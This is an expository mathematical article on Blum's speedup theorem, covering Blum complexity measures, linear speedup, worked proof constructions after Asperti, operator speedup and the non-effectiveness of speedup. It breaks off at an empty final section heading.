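# Blum's speedup theorem and the limits of claims to a fastest algorithm

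## What a claim to the fastest algorithm has to specify

Blum's speedup theorem is a result in computational complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or other resources computations need. Manuel Blum published it in *A machine-independent theory of the complexity of recursive functions* (1967). The theorem shows that for some tasks no program is the fastest, or even close to it, because for any program that carries out the task, another is enormously faster on all but finitely many inputs. Leonid Levin and Marcus Hutter later each described a program that is, in an exact sense, about as fast as any other. All three results are correct and don't contradict each other, because they concern different problems and different sets of competing programs. A claim that some program is the fastest is therefore neither true nor false until certain things are specified, including the problem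 and the competing programs.

### Programs and what they cost

A program is a finite text of instructions. It takes a whole number or a string of symbols as input, and either stops with an output or runs forever. A function is computable if some program outputs its value after finitely many steps, for every input. Each computable function has infinitely many programs, since one can always add useless instructions to a program or choose another method. For this reason Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971), in *An Overview of the Theory of Computational Complexity*, assign measures of resource use, such as running time, to programs and not directly to functions. A function's resource use cannot in general be defined as that of its most efficient program, because some functions have no most efficient program, as Meyer and Fischer (1972) explain in *Computational speed-up by effective operators*.

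Write T(p, x) for the cost of running program p on input x. The cost could be the number of steps, the amount of memory, or something more exotic. Blum imposed only two conditions, and any T that meets them, for a numbered list of programs covering everything computable, is now called a Blum measure:

1. T(p, x) has a value exactly when p stops on x.
2. Some program can decide, for every p, x and m, whether T(p, x) = m.

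Running time meets both conditions. A program that stops has taken a definite number of steps, and one can find out whether p takes exactly m steps on x by running it for up to m steps and checking whether it stops at step m. For memory, the usual model is the Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite control unit that reads and writes symbols on one or more unbounded tapes, moving at most one square per step. Such a machine can loop forever inside a small stretch of tape, so Meyer and Fischer leave the memory cost undefined in that case. The second condition still holds, because such a loop can be detected. With q internal states, s tape symbols and a single tape of which it uses m squares, a machine has at most q × m × sᵐ different configurations. If it runs for more steps than that without leaving the m squares or stopping, it has repeated a configuration and will never stop.

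Program length does not meet both conditions. A program of 300 characters has length 300 on every input, including those on which it never stops, and this violates the first condition. Declaring the length undefined wherever the program runs forever would satisfy the first condition but violate the second, because deciding whether the redefined length equals 300 would mean deciding whether the program stops. This is Turing's halting problem, which no program solves. Length is still worth measuring, but it is a property of the program's text rather than its run, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft give it separate axioms.

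The two conditions are strong enough to relate all Blum measures to one another by a computable bound. Let T and T′ be two Blum measures over the same numbered list of programs. Given x and m, take those of the first x programs for which T(p, x) or T′(p, x) equals m, and let r(x, m) be the largest value that either measure has for them on input x, or zero if there are none. The second condition lets us find these programs, and the first guarantees that a program with a value in one measure also has a value in the other, so r is computable. For every program p, T′(p, x) is at most r(x, T(p, x)) once x is at least as large as p's number in the list. A function that needs few resources in one measure therefore can't need arbitrarily many in another. But r can be astronomically large, so this bound is of little help in comparing actual programs.

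A claim that quadratic time is the best possible may hold for one type of machine but not for another, so it has to specify the machine. A simple example from Levin's *Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) is the problem of deciding whether a string consists of some word written twice. A Turing machine with one tape has to move back and forth between the two halves, and the method in Levin's notes takes on the order of n² steps for a string of length n. A pointer machine, whose memory is a network of nodes with links that the program can follow, keeps links to the two places being compared and needs only on the order of n steps.

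### Why finitely many inputs settle nothing

Suppose timings show that program p beats every known competitor on a million test inputs. Someone could add a table of those inputs and their answers to any slow but correct program for the same function. The new program looks up its input in the table, prints the stored answer if it finds a match, and otherwise runs the slow program. On the test inputs it does little more than read the input, so it beats p wherever p does substantially more than that, even though the underlying method is no better than before.

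Hartmanis and Stearns (1965), in *On the Computational Complexity of Algorithms*, proved a precise form of this for machines that print infinite sequences of zeros and ones. If two sequences differ in only finitely many places, any time bound that suffices for one suffices for the other, because a machine can store the differences in its finite control unit without taking extra time. Speed on a finite set of inputs therefore depends on which answers a program has stored, and it doesn't measure how hard the function is.

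The theory therefore compares programs almost everywhere, that is, on all but finitely many inputs. If p is not at least as fast as q almost everywhere, then q is faster than p on infinitely many inputs. This is weaker than q being faster almost everywhere, though the two are easy to confuse. A claim to be fastest on every input would almost never be true, because for any given input some competing program has the answer built in. To match all these competitors, a program would have to answer each input about as quickly as it can be read.

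An almost-everywhere claim sets no bound on where the exceptions end, so no benchmark, however large, can confirm or refute it. Van Emde Boas (1975), in *Ten Years of Speedup*, reports the standard objection that a program which becomes faster only on inputs beyond 10¹⁰⁰⁰ is worthless in practice, and Hartmanis and Hopcroft concede that a working programmer usually cares about a specific input or a finite range. The objection is fair, but a claim about a finite range needs some further restriction, such as a cap on program length, because otherwise the fastest program is a lookup table.

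### Why constant factors do not count

The next difficulty is that "fastest", taken literally, asks for too much. A program that is two steps slower than another, or five per cent slower, is for most purposes just as good. To make "just as good" exact, fix a computable function R that never decreases and always satisfies R(m) > m, and call it the overhead factor. (The name is traditional, although R need not be multiplication by anything.) A program p for a function f is R-optimal if, for every program q that computes f,

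T(p, x) ≤ R(T(q, x)) for almost every x.

This means that no rival beats p by more than the overhead, except perhaps on finitely many inputs. Suppose p takes 3n² steps on inputs of length n and the allowed overhead is R(m) = 10m. A rival that takes n²/2 steps is consistent with the claim, since ten times its step count is 5n², which is more than 3n². A rival that takes n^1.5 steps refutes the claim, because 3n² exceeds 10n^1.5 from n = 12 onwards. With the larger overhead R(m) = m², the n^1.5 rival would be consistent with the claim, since the square of its step count is n³, which exceeds 3n² once n is above 3.

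How generous must R be? On Turing machines a fixed constant factor is already too strict, and the reason is a theorem that Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965, two years before Blum's paper. Their trick is to enlarge the alphabet. If one tape square holds a pair of old symbols, and the control unit remembers the neighbouring squares as well, then the new machine has all the information it needs to do two old steps in one. Packing more symbols into each square gives a larger gain. In the form that textbooks now use, for every constant c and every Turing machine with at least two tapes that solves a problem in f(n) steps, another with the same number of tapes solves it in at most

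f(n)/c + 2n + 3

steps. The term 2n + 3 pays for reading the input and rewriting it in the new alphabet. After that, six steps of the new machine do the work of m old ones, where m is the number of old symbols in each new one, so m a little above 6c is enough. For f(n) = n², c = 10 and n = 1000, a million steps become 102,003. The bill arrives elsewhere: with three old symbols and some sixty of them to a square, the new alphabet has more than 10²⁸ symbols.

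Now let the overhead be R(m) = Cm for some constant C, and let p be any such machine whose running time f(n) grows faster than n. Applying the theorem with c = 2C gives another machine for the same function whose time, multiplied by C, is f(n)/2 + C(2n + 3), which is less than f(n) for all large n. So p is not R-optimal, and because p and C were arbitrary, the same holds for every such machine that takes more than linear time, whatever constant is fixed in advance.

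A claim to the fastest algorithm can allow for linear speedup in two ways. Van Emde Boas chooses an R that grows faster than every constant multiple of m, meaning that R(m)/m tends to infinity. A program that sorts n numbers in time proportional to n log n can then sensibly be called R-optimal. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, instead fixes the machine, including its alphabet, and runs every program on it. He remarks that linear speedup is "cheating somewhat anyway". *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms, Circuit Lower Bounds and Pseudorandomness*, a 2016 paper on speedups of a different kind, likewise treats the linear speedup theorem as a simple trick that depends on the model of computation. Anyone who claims a specific constant should therefore say which machine it applies to.

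If the overhead can be chosen after the program, it can also be made so large that any program for a computable function counts as optimal. Suppose every program reads its whole input, so that T(q, x) is at least the length of x. Take any program p for a computable function, however wasteful, and let R(m) be one more than the largest cost of p on inputs of length up to m. This R is computable. For any other program q for the same function, R(T(q, x)) is at least R(length of x), which is larger than T(p, x), so p is R-optimal.

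### Five things to state

A claim that a program is the fastest has a definite meaning once it states the following.

1. The problem: which function the program computes, and on which inputs.
2. The measure: time, memory or another Blum measure, and on which machine.
3. The rivals: all programs for the function, or only some of them, for instance those that come with a proof of correctness.
4. The overhead: how much slower than a rival the program may be, and whether that allowance is the same for all rivals or depends on the rival.
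5. The exceptions: none, finitely many inputs, or infinitely many.

Sorting shows why the third item matters. Suppose the rivals can learn about the numbers only by comparing two at a time. A list of n numbers can be in any of n! orders, and each comparison is guaranteed to rule out at most half of those that remain. Any such algorithm therefore needs at least 22 comparisons for some orders of ten numbers, and in general the minimum for the worst case grows like n log n. Merge sort, which splits the list in two, sorts each half and merges them, achieves this up to a constant factor, so it has a good claim to be the fastest within that class. A program that looks at the digits of the numbers is outside the class, so the lower bound does not apply to it.

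The fourth item depends on the order of the quantifiers. The claim "there is a constant C such that no rival is more than C times faster" is much stronger than "for each rival there is a constant C such that the rival is at most C times faster". The alphabet trick refutes the first claim for Turing machines but not the second.

### What Blum, Levin and Hutter proved

Blum's theorem takes the strictest reading of the third item, all programs whatever, and the most forgiving reading of the fourth, any computable overhead one cares to name. Even so, some functions have no optimal program:

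> For every Blum measure T and every overhead factor R, there is a computable function f such that, for every program p that computes f, there is a program q that also computes f and satisfies R(T(q, x)) ≤ T(p, x) for almost every x.

A function f has R-speedup if, for every program that computes f, another program for f is faster by the margin R sets on all but finitely many inputs. This is a stronger condition than having no R-optimal program, for which it is enough that the other program is faster by that margin on infinitely many inputs.

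The order of the quantifiers matters. The overhead R is chosen first and f is then constructed for it, so a larger R requires a different f. No single f can work for every R, by the argument about generous overheads above. The faster program q depends on p, and the finite set of exceptions depends on both programs.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft use the example R(m) = 2ᵐ. For any program that computes f, another runs in at most the logarithm of its time, a third in at most the logarithm of that, and so on forever. If the first program needs 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ steps on an input that is not an exception at any of the next three stages, the second needs at most 65,536, the third at most 16 and the fourth at most 4. This cannot continue forever on a fixed input, because step counts are whole numbers, so each input must be an exception again and again along the chain. The endless improvement is a property of the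 function as a whole, and only a finite part of it can be seen at any single input.

Hartmanis and Hopcroft compare a computer that has a rich set of operations and a speed beyond anything physical with one that performs a single operation every hundred years. Running time in seconds is a Blum measure on both computers, so a computable function h relates the two measures. If a function f has a speedup larger than h, then for every program that computes f on the fast computer, another program computes f on the slow one and finishes sooner for all sufficiently large inputs. Faster hardware therefore cannot make up for using the worse program, although there is no general way to find the better one.

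Blum's theorem proves that functions with no fastest algorithm exist, but it does not establish whether any of them are functions people want to compute. The proof constructs one for the purpose, and *Conspiracies between Learning Algorithms* makes the same reservation when it contrasts Blum's artificial function with natural computational tasks. Levin's version of the theorem shows at least that f need not have large values and can simply answer a yes-or-no question. The theorem does refute the general idea that every computable function has an inherent complexity. Asperti (2015), in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*, counts this as the main corollary.

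The two positive results change other items on the list of what a claim must specify. Levin showed that for problems whose proposed answers a program can check, one search program is as fast as every rival up to a constant factor. That factor depends on the rival but not on the input, and the rival's time must include the time for checking. For any well-specified problem, Hutter constructed a program that takes at most five times the proven time bound of any rival proven correct, plus additive terms that usually matter less and less as inputs grow.

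### Where the theorem came from

Michael Rabin first tried to axiomatize the difficulty of computation in a 1959 lecture and a 1960 technical report at the Hebrew University in Jerusalem. Hartmanis and Stearns then studied running time on one concrete model and named the field "computational complexity". Blum, influenced by Rabin's work, found the two conditions that make the theory independent of any particular machine. They go back to his 1964 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, under Marvin Minsky, and the paper followed in the *Journal of the ACM* in April 1967. Its abstract describes two functions, one that is enormously hard to compute yet has a "nearly quickest" program, which no other program beats by much, and the function with speedup.

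The original proof used the recursion theorem, which lets a program refer to its own text. Hartmanis and Hopcroft thought that this obscured a simple idea, and in 1971 they found a proof that doesn't need the recursion theorem. They first proved the speedup theorem for the amount of tape a Turing machine uses, where a program can reuse the same squares for successive calculations. They then used the function r to extend it to every other Blum measure.

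## Constructing a function that has no fastest program

The proof of Blum's theorem numbers all programs, gives each one a time budget for every input, and constructs a function f that differs somewhere from the output of each program that ever finishes within its budget. Any program that computes f must therefore exceed its budget on all but a few inputs. The budgets shrink along the list, so on the same input an early program is allowed to run far longer than a later one, and most of the work of computing f goes into checking the early programs. But any finite group of them can affect f at only finitely many inputs, so a program that skips the group is much faster and still gives the right value at all but those inputs.

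The proof below follows Asperti, who designed his version so that a computer could check it. The measure is running time on a fixed machine, and the extension to other Blum measures comes after the main argument.

### Budgets and cancellation

We number the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let h(i, x) be a computable function, chosen later. The budget of program i on input y is h(i+1, y). We use i+1 instead of i because the program that eventually beats program i will skip programs 0 to i and start at i+1.

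Program i is cancelled at x if x is the smallest input greater than i on which the program halts within its budget, meaning that T(i, x) ≤ h(i+1, x). Each program is cancelled at most once, and many never are. Blum's second condition lets us decide whether i is cancelled at x, since we only have to compare T(i, y) with h(i+1, y) for each y from i+1 to x.

Now define a whole family of functions, one for each whole number u:

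g_u(x) = 1 + the largest output on x of any program i with u ≤ i < x that is cancelled at x.

If there is no such program, g_u(x) is 1. Each g_u is computable, because only finitely many programs are considered at any x and each one that qualifies has halted within a known bound. The function f of the theorem is g_0. The function g_1 leaves out the first program, g_2 leaves out the first two, and so on.

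Suppose the list begins with the five programs below, and program i has a budget of 2^(y−i) steps on input y. That gives it 2 steps on input i+1, 4 on the next input, then 8, and so on.

| Program | Output on y | Steps on y | Cancelled at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | none (runs forever) | no limit | never |
| 2 | y² | y + 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 2^y | never |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Only program 0 is considered at input 1. It needs 3 steps but has a budget of 2, so g_0(1) = 1. At input 2 its budget is 4 steps, and it finishes with output 5 and is cancelled, so g_0(2) = 1 + 5 = 6. Program 2 exceeds its budget on input 3, where it needs 4 steps and has 2, and on input 4, where it needs 5 and has 4. On input 5 it needs 6 steps, has 8, and outputs 25. Program 4 is first considered at input 5, where its budget of 2 steps is just enough, and it outputs 0. So g_0(5) = 1 + 25 + 0 = 26, which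 differs from both outputs.

| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_0(x) | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| g_1(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 26 |
| g_3(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These values stay the same whatever programs come later in the list, because only programs numbered below x can affect the value at x. Program 3 gives the wrong answer at inputs 2 and 5, but it is never cancelled because it always takes eight times its budget. The construction only has to cancel the wrong programs that are quick.

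Computing g_0(1000) directly requires running program 1 for its full budget of 2^999 steps, even though the run doesn't affect the result. Computing g_2(1000) skips programs 0 and 1, and no remaining program has a budget above 2^998 steps. Skipping a program therefore halves the largest budget in this toy example, but the theorem needs budgets spaced so that skipping one more program gains the whole factor R.

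Adding 1 to the largest output would not work for a function with yes-or-no values, such as the one in Levin's statement of the theorem. If one program answers 0 and another answers 1 on the same input, no single answer contradicts both. Hartmanis and Hopcroft (1971) therefore cancel only the lowest-numbered eligible program at each input and leave the others for later inputs. Only finitely many programs are ahead of any given one, so a program that keeps finishing within its budget is eventually cancelled. This requires some extra bookkeeping, because the input at which a program is cancelled now depends on the programs ahead of it, whereas in Asperti's version it depends only on the program and its budget.

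### Two facts that hold for any budgets

First, for every u, g_u(x) = g_0(x) for all but finitely many x. The two definitions differ only in how they treat programs 0 to u−1. Each of these programs is cancelled at most once, so beyond some input none of them is cancelled, and the same programs count towards both functions. In the toy example, g_3 differs from g_0 only at inputs 2 and 5, because program 1 is never cancelled.

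The second fact concerns a program i that computes g_0. Such a program overruns its budget on every input above i:

T(i, x) > h(i+1, x) for every x > i.

Suppose program i did finish within its budget on some input above i, and let x be the first such input. The construction would cancel program i at x and use its output there in computing g_0(x), so g_0(x) would be at least one more than that output. Program i would therefore give the wrong value at x, contrary to assumption.

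Both arguments require only that h be computable. A correct program would have to exceed the budgets whether they were tiny or astronomical. The remaining step is to choose them so that g_(i+1) needs far less than program i's budget.

### Choosing the budgets

To compute g_u(x) directly, we run each program i from u to x−1 on the inputs i+1, i+2, …, x, stopping any run that exceeds its budget. If x is the first input on which program i finishes within its budget, we keep its output. We then add 1 to the largest output kept. This takes at most (x−u)² runs, since there are x−u programs with at most x−u inputs each.

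Let s(i, y, m) be the cost of running program i on input y until it either halts or has used up m steps. For ordinary machines s is not much larger than m. Levin describes a universal Turing machine that simulates t steps of another machine in c²t steps, where c is the length of the other machine's list of commands. We may assume that s never decreases when any of its arguments grows. Assume also that h(i, y) never increases with i and never decreases with y. Then no single run costs more than s(x, x, h(u+1, x)), and so

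cost of g_u(x) ≤ (x−u)² · s(x, x, h(u+1, x)).

On the left is g_u, but the right side involves only the budget with index u+1. The cost of each function in the family therefore depends on budgets further down the list, and we can choose the budgets starting from the far end. Given the overhead factor R, let b(u, x) = 1 whenever x ≤ u, and otherwise let

b(u, x) = (x−u)² · s(x, x, R(b(u+1, x))).

For example, b(0, 3) depends on b(1, 3), which depends on b(2, 3), which depends on b(3, 3), which equals 1. The calculation always ends, and it never refers to g_u or to the actual running time of any program that computes g_u.

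Now set h(i, x) = R(b(i, x)). This choice meets the two assumptions about h, because R and s return at least the number of steps one puts into them. The bound on the cost of g_u then reads

cost of g_u(x) ≤ b(u, x),

which is the third and last fact the proof needs.

### From a pseudo-speedup to a true speedup

Suppose program i computes f, that is, g_0. By the second fact its running time is greater than R(b(i+1, x)) on every input above i. By the third, the direct program for g_(i+1) takes at most b(i+1, x) steps. Call this program q′. Since R never decreases,

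R(T(q′, x)) ≤ R(b(i+1, x)) < T(i, x) for every x > i.

By the first fact, q′ gives the same value as f on almost every input. So q′ is a pseudo-speedup of program i, meaning that it is faster by the required margin but may be wrong on finitely many inputs.

The errors can be corrected with a table of the inputs on which g_(i+1) and f differ, together with the correct values of f. The program q looks up each input in this table and runs q′ if the input is not listed, so q computes f on every input. Such a program exists because the table is finite, but no general method computes the table from the program one wants to speed up.

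So far the calculation has left out some costs: reading the input, consulting the table, keeping track of the runs and working out the budgets. A small change to R at the start takes care of all of them. Instead of R, use a function R′ that is at least R(m²) for every m and that a program can compute in time proportional to its value. One can obtain such a function by adding to R(m²) the number of steps it takes to work out R(0), R(1), …, R(m²). With budgets that are this cheap to compute, the true cost of q is at most K · b(i+1, x) for some constant K, almost everywhere. Because of the factor (x−u)² in its definition, b(i+1, x) grows without limit and is eventually larger than K. From then on

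T(i, x) > R(b(i+1, x)²) ≥ R(K · b(i+1, x)) ≥ R(T(q, x)),

and this proves the theorem for running time.

Any other Blum measure follows by means of the function r that relates two measures to each other. Write steps(p, x) for running time and T(p, x) for the other measure, and enlarge r so that it never decreases in either argument. Carry out the construction for running time, with the overhead factor r(m, R(r(m, m))) in place of R, and let B stand for b(i+1, x)². For almost every x, B is at least as large as x and as steps(q, x). Therefore

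r(x, T(i, x)) ≥ steps(i, x) > r(B, R(r(B, B))) ≥ r(x, R(T(q, x))).

Since r never decreases, the first expression can exceed the last only if T(i, x) is greater than R(T(q, x)), which is the speedup in the new measure.

### What skipping one more program saves

The size of the bounds is easiest to see with R(t) = 2^t and free simulation, so that running a program for m steps costs exactly m and nothing else costs anything. Then s(x, x, m) = m, and b(u, x) depends only on the difference d = x−u. It starts at 1 for d = 0 and continues by the rule

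b(d) = d² · 2^b(d−1).

The first values are 1, then 1 · 2¹ = 2, then 4 · 2² = 16, then 9 · 2¹⁶ = 589,824, and then 16 · 2^589,824. The last has 177,556 digits. For comparison, Levin estimates that the visible universe contains fewer than 2³⁰⁶ atoms.

| Bound on the cost of | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_0(x) | 2 | 16 | 589,824 | 16 · 2^589,824 |
| g_1(x) | 1 | 2 | 16 | 589,824 |
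| g_2(x) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 16 |
| g_3(x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Each row is the row above it shifted one place to the right. At input 4, leaving out program 0 lowers the bound from a number with 177,556 digits to 589,824, and leaving out program 1 as well lowers it to 16. The first drop is so large because program 0's budget there is 2^589,824 steps. In general, leaving out one more program reduces the bound to its base-2 logarithm or less.

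Suppose that program 7 computes f. Its budget on input 11 is 2^b(3), so it must take more than 2^589,824 steps there, while the program that skips programs 0 to 7 takes at most 589,824 steps. On input 12, the program that skips them may take as many as 16 · 2^589,824 steps, but program 7 takes more than 2^(16 · 2^589,824).

The faster program, with its table of corrections, is also in the list. It must come after program 7. If its number were 7 or less, its budget would be at least as large as program 7's, and it would have to exceed that budget too. Suppose its number is 1,000,000. The proof then guarantees only that it exceeds its budget on inputs above 1,000,000, so the next speedup might not begin until after that point. The chain of ever faster programs therefore continues down the list without end, and the guarantees begin at larger and larger inputs.

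The functions from this construction are very hard, since every program for them has to exceed budgets that grow like towers of exponents, but speedup also occurs among much easier functions. Van Emde Boas reports a theorem of Schnorr and Stumpf, who modified the construction and analysed its running time carefully. They showed that programs which take only slightly more than log x steps, roughly the time needed to read x, can sometimes be sped up by more than a constant factor.

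Asperti's version also limits how hard f is to compute. A function is primitive recursive if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before each loop starts. Almost every function met in practice is primitive recursive, and so are many that are hopelessly slow to compute. If R is primitive recursive, then so are b, the budgets and f. Speedup therefore does not depend on searches with no limit known in advance. Meyer and Fischer had stated a similar result for memory without proof, referring to Dennis Ritchie's 1968 doctoral thesis for the analysis.

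### Why older proofs needed the recursion theorem

In the proof above, program i's budget is R applied to an upper bound on the cost of g_(i+1). Young (1973), in *Easy constructions in complexity theory*, applied R to the actual cost, which seems more natural but makes the definition circular. The cost of g_(i+1) depends on the program that computes it, and that program needs the budgets of programs i+1, i+2 and so on. Those budgets depend on the costs of g_(i+2), g_(i+3) and so on, which the same program computes for other values of u. In a passage that Asperti quotes, Young openly assumes that a function's definition may use the time taken to compute its earlier values, as well as the values themselves.

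Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem makes such a definition legitimate. It states that for every computable way of transforming programs, there is a program that computes the same function as its own transform. A program can therefore simulate itself on other inputs and count the steps. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting program halts, which needs a separate proof. Asperti notes that halting takes up a good part of the argument in Nigel Cutland's textbook account of the speedup theorem, and Cutland calls the proof probably the most difficult in his book.

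Young's proof was nevertheless simpler than earlier ones. It removed their priority mechanisms, the rules for deciding which program to deal with first when several compete, and kept only the most transparent uses of the recursion theorem. Young also observed that for some reasonable measures the proof could avoid the recursion theorem entirely.

Van Emde Boas used the theorem in only one, separate step. In his proof, the running time of one fixed program e determines all the budgets. On input x, program j's budget is the time e takes on input x−j. The function f is again 1 plus the largest output of the programs that finish within budget for the first time, and the faster program has its table of corrections built in from the start. Combining and simulating programs adds some running time, which he bounds by a computable function C. The proof then works if the running time of e grows fast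 enough that T(e, x+1) is always greater than R(C(T(e, x))).

He uses the recursion theorem to obtain a program e that, on any input x above 0, first tests whether its own running time on x is at most R(C(T(e, x−1))). If it is, e must output one more than its own output on x. No number is one more than itself, so the running time must always exceed this limit. Blum's second condition makes the test computable in every Blum measure, so this proof needs no transfer from one measure to another.

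Asperti avoids the theorem with two observations. Any upper bound on the complexity of g_u works as well as the exact complexity, and one can leave h open in the definition of g_u and choose it only after estimating that complexity. This is why b could be calculated above from b(x, x) = 1 without mentioning g_u. In exchange, the proof needs a more detailed estimate of the complexity of g_u, including a guarantee that the budgets take few resources to compute. Hartmanis and Hopcroft had made a similar exchange in 1971, but only for the memory of Turing machines. The estimate is simple in that case because a machine that reuses its tape needs only enough memory for the largest simulation, not for the sum of them all. Their budgets come from the sequence h(1) = 1, h(n) = r(h(n−1)) + 1, where r is their overhead factor. For r(n) = 2ⁿ the sequence begins 1, 3, 9, 513, 2⁵¹³ + 1, with no factor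 like (x−u)².

Asperti checked his proof with Matita, a program that verifies each step of a formal proof. Rather than formalise a particular machine, he took as axioms what the argument requires, chiefly a function that runs program i on input x within a given limit and reports either the output or a failure, together with assumptions about the cost of basic operations. The formal theorem covers the pseudo-speedup but not the table of corrections. Matita's logic is constructive, so a proof that something exists must show how to find it. The formal proof therefore derives a contradiction from assuming that g_u and g_0 differ at arbitrarily large inputs, without naming a last input at which they differ.

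### From functions to operators

The overhead factor R compares the running times of two programs on the same input. Meyer and Fischer proved a stronger theorem in which the comparison may involve the faster program's running time on many inputs. Their theorem uses operators. An operator takes a whole function t and returns another function Γ(t), and it is effective if each value of Γ(t) can be computed from finitely many values of t. In *Effective operations on partial functions*, Matos transcribes two examples from Cutland's textbook, doubling and the running sum. At x, doubling gives 2t(x), which requires only t(x), while the running sum gives t(0) + t(1) + … + t(x), which requires x+1 values of t.

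A function f has Γ-speedup if, for every program p that computes f, some program q computes f in time t, where Γ(t)(x) ≤ T(p, x) for almost every x. Ordinary R-speedup is the case Γ(t)(x) = R(t(x)). Meyer and Fischer proved that for every effective operator Γ that maps total functions to total functions, some computable function has Γ-speedup. If Γ is the running sum, q can run on all inputs from 0 to x in no more time than p takes on x alone. Self-composition, Γ(t)(x) = t(t(x)), is more drastic. If q takes x² steps, p must take at least x⁴, and if q takes 2^x steps, p must take at least 2^(2^x). The margin grows with q's running time, whereas in R-speedup the function R is fixed in advance.

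The recursion that defined b does not work for all operators. For example, the shift, Γ(t)(x) = t(x+1), requires q to be faster on input x+1 than p is on input x. The value b(u, x) would then depend on b(u+1, x+1), which would depend on b(u+2, x+2), and so on. The difference between x and u stays the same, so the calculation never reaches a starting value.

Spacing the bounds differently solves the problem for the shift. Take a very fast-growing function F and let b(u, x) be F(⌊x/(u+1)⌋), where the brackets mean rounding down. At x = 60 the first three bounds are F(60), F(30) and F(20). At x = 61 the third is still F(20), because 61/3 rounds down to 20, and this is far below the second bound at x = 60. The gap between x/(u+1) and (x+1)/(u+2) grows without limit as x increases. So if F grows fast enough for a given margin, each bound at x exceeds the next bound at x + 1 by that margin, for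 all but finitely many x. Young's proof extends to operators in general without much change.

Van Emde Boas calls a sequence of functions a complexity sequence for f if, for each function in the sequence, some program for f runs within it, and every program for f exceeds at least one of them, in both cases almost everywhere. The functions b(0, x), b(1, x), b(2, x) and so on in the construction above form such a sequence. He reports a result by Claus-Peter Schnorr that any sequence whose members are far enough apart, and not too hard to compute relative to their size, is a complexity sequence for some computable function. Conversely, every function with a sufficiently strong speedup has a complexity sequence of this kind, so an endless descending series of bounds is not peculiar to Blum's construction.

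Meyer and Fischer also bounded the memory that Turing machines need to compute some functions with self-composition speedup. If R is a computable function whose computation needs an amount of tape at most doubly exponential in its value, then there is a function f with self-composition speedup for which every program uses at least R(x) squares of tape on almost every input x. Some program for f uses no more than R(R(…R(x)…)) squares, with R applied x times.

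## Why the faster programs cannot be computed from the slower ones

The proof of the speedup theorem constructs every part of the faster program except its table of corrections, which it only shows to exist. Van Emde Boas found that newcomers tend to overlook this and conclude that speedup is effective, meaning that an algorithm can turn each program into a faster one.

### One number between 0 and u

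Suppose program i computes f, and let u = i+1, so that the faster program ignores programs 0 to u−1. Without corrections, its answers are wrong only at inputs where the construction cancels one of the ignored programs, and there are at most u such inputs. A table could store these inputs with their correct values, but Floyd's unpublished draft *The speedup theorem* (1984) uses only a single cut-off, an input beyond which the construction cancels none of the ignored programs. No one can say in advance how large this cut-off will be. Up to the cut-off, the faster program still checks programs 0 to u−1, saving no time, and after it the program skips them.

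Van Emde Boas describes a third possibility, storing only the number v of ignored programs that the construction ever cancels. On input x, the faster program checks the inputs from 1 to x in order for cancellations of ignored programs, stopping after the input at which the count reaches v. If v is correct, the search takes the same amount of computation on every larger input, and this fixed amount soon becomes negligible.

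In the toy example with five programs, suppose the faster program ignores programs 0, 1 and 2. The construction cancels program 0 at input 2 and program 2 at input 5, and it never cancels program 1. The right number of cancellations for the ignored programs is therefore 2.

| Stored number v | Answers | Ignored programs cost nothing extra |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | wrong at 2 and 5 | from the start |
| 1 | wrong at 5 | above input 2, apart from a fixed cost |
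| 2 | all correct | above input 5, apart from a fixed cost |
| 3 | all correct | never |

If v is too small, the program gives up the search early and makes mistakes. If v is too large, it keeps looking for a cancellation that never comes, so its answers are correct but it saves no time. (Van Emde Boas calls the candidates about equally efficient, which is true only up to the right number.)

The program we are looking for is one of u + 1 programs, all of which we can write down. Even for u = 1,000,000, the missing information fits into 20 binary digits. But to find out that the construction never cancels program 1, we would have to check infinitely many inputs. If we keep the search running, the count of cancelled programs will eventually reach the right number and stay there, but we have no way to tell when it has.

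This explains why the construction doesn't provide an algorithm for speeding up programs. It doesn't rule out another method of finding the faster programs, and Blum needed two attempts to rule one out.

### Running a whole list of programs in parallel

A program q is R-faster than p if R(T(q, x)) ≤ T(p, x) for almost every x. A corollary in Blum's 1967 paper is that, if R is large enough, no algorithm that lists only programs for f will include, for every program that computes f, an R-faster one.

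To prove this, suppose an algorithm lists programs q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on, all of which compute f. We define a program P that works in rounds. In each round, P runs the listing algorithm for one more step, then runs every program listed so far for one more step on the input x. As soon as one of them finishes, P returns its output and stops. P therefore also computes f.

To bound P's running time on x, suppose q_k enters the list in round s and needs m steps on x. Then P stops by round s + m and never has more than s + m programs to run in a round, so it carries out at most about (s + m)² steps. If q_k enters in round 50 and needs 1,000 steps, the bound is roughly 1.1 million. Switching between programs also takes time on a real machine, but the total is still at most a fixed polynomial in s + m.

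The number s doesn't depend on x, while m grows with the length of x if programs read their whole input. So if R grows faster than every polynomial, as R(m) = 2ᵐ does, then T(P, x) < R(T(q_k, x)) for almost every x. Therefore no program in the list is R-faster than P, which proves the corollary for running time.

The argument requires every listed program to be correct, because a single wrong one could finish first and make P wrong. It therefore doesn't apply to a list of all programs. Van Emde Boas points out that no algorithm can list exactly the programs that compute f, and the same is true of every computable function.

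If f has R-speedup, some program q is R-faster than P. Then q is also faster than each program q_k in the list on almost every input, since R(T(q, x)) ≤ T(P, x) < R(T(q_k, x)). So for any method that produces only correct programs for f, even one that runs forever and keeps improving, there is a single program that it never produces and that is faster, on almost every input, than each program it does produce.

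### The inference Blum withdrew

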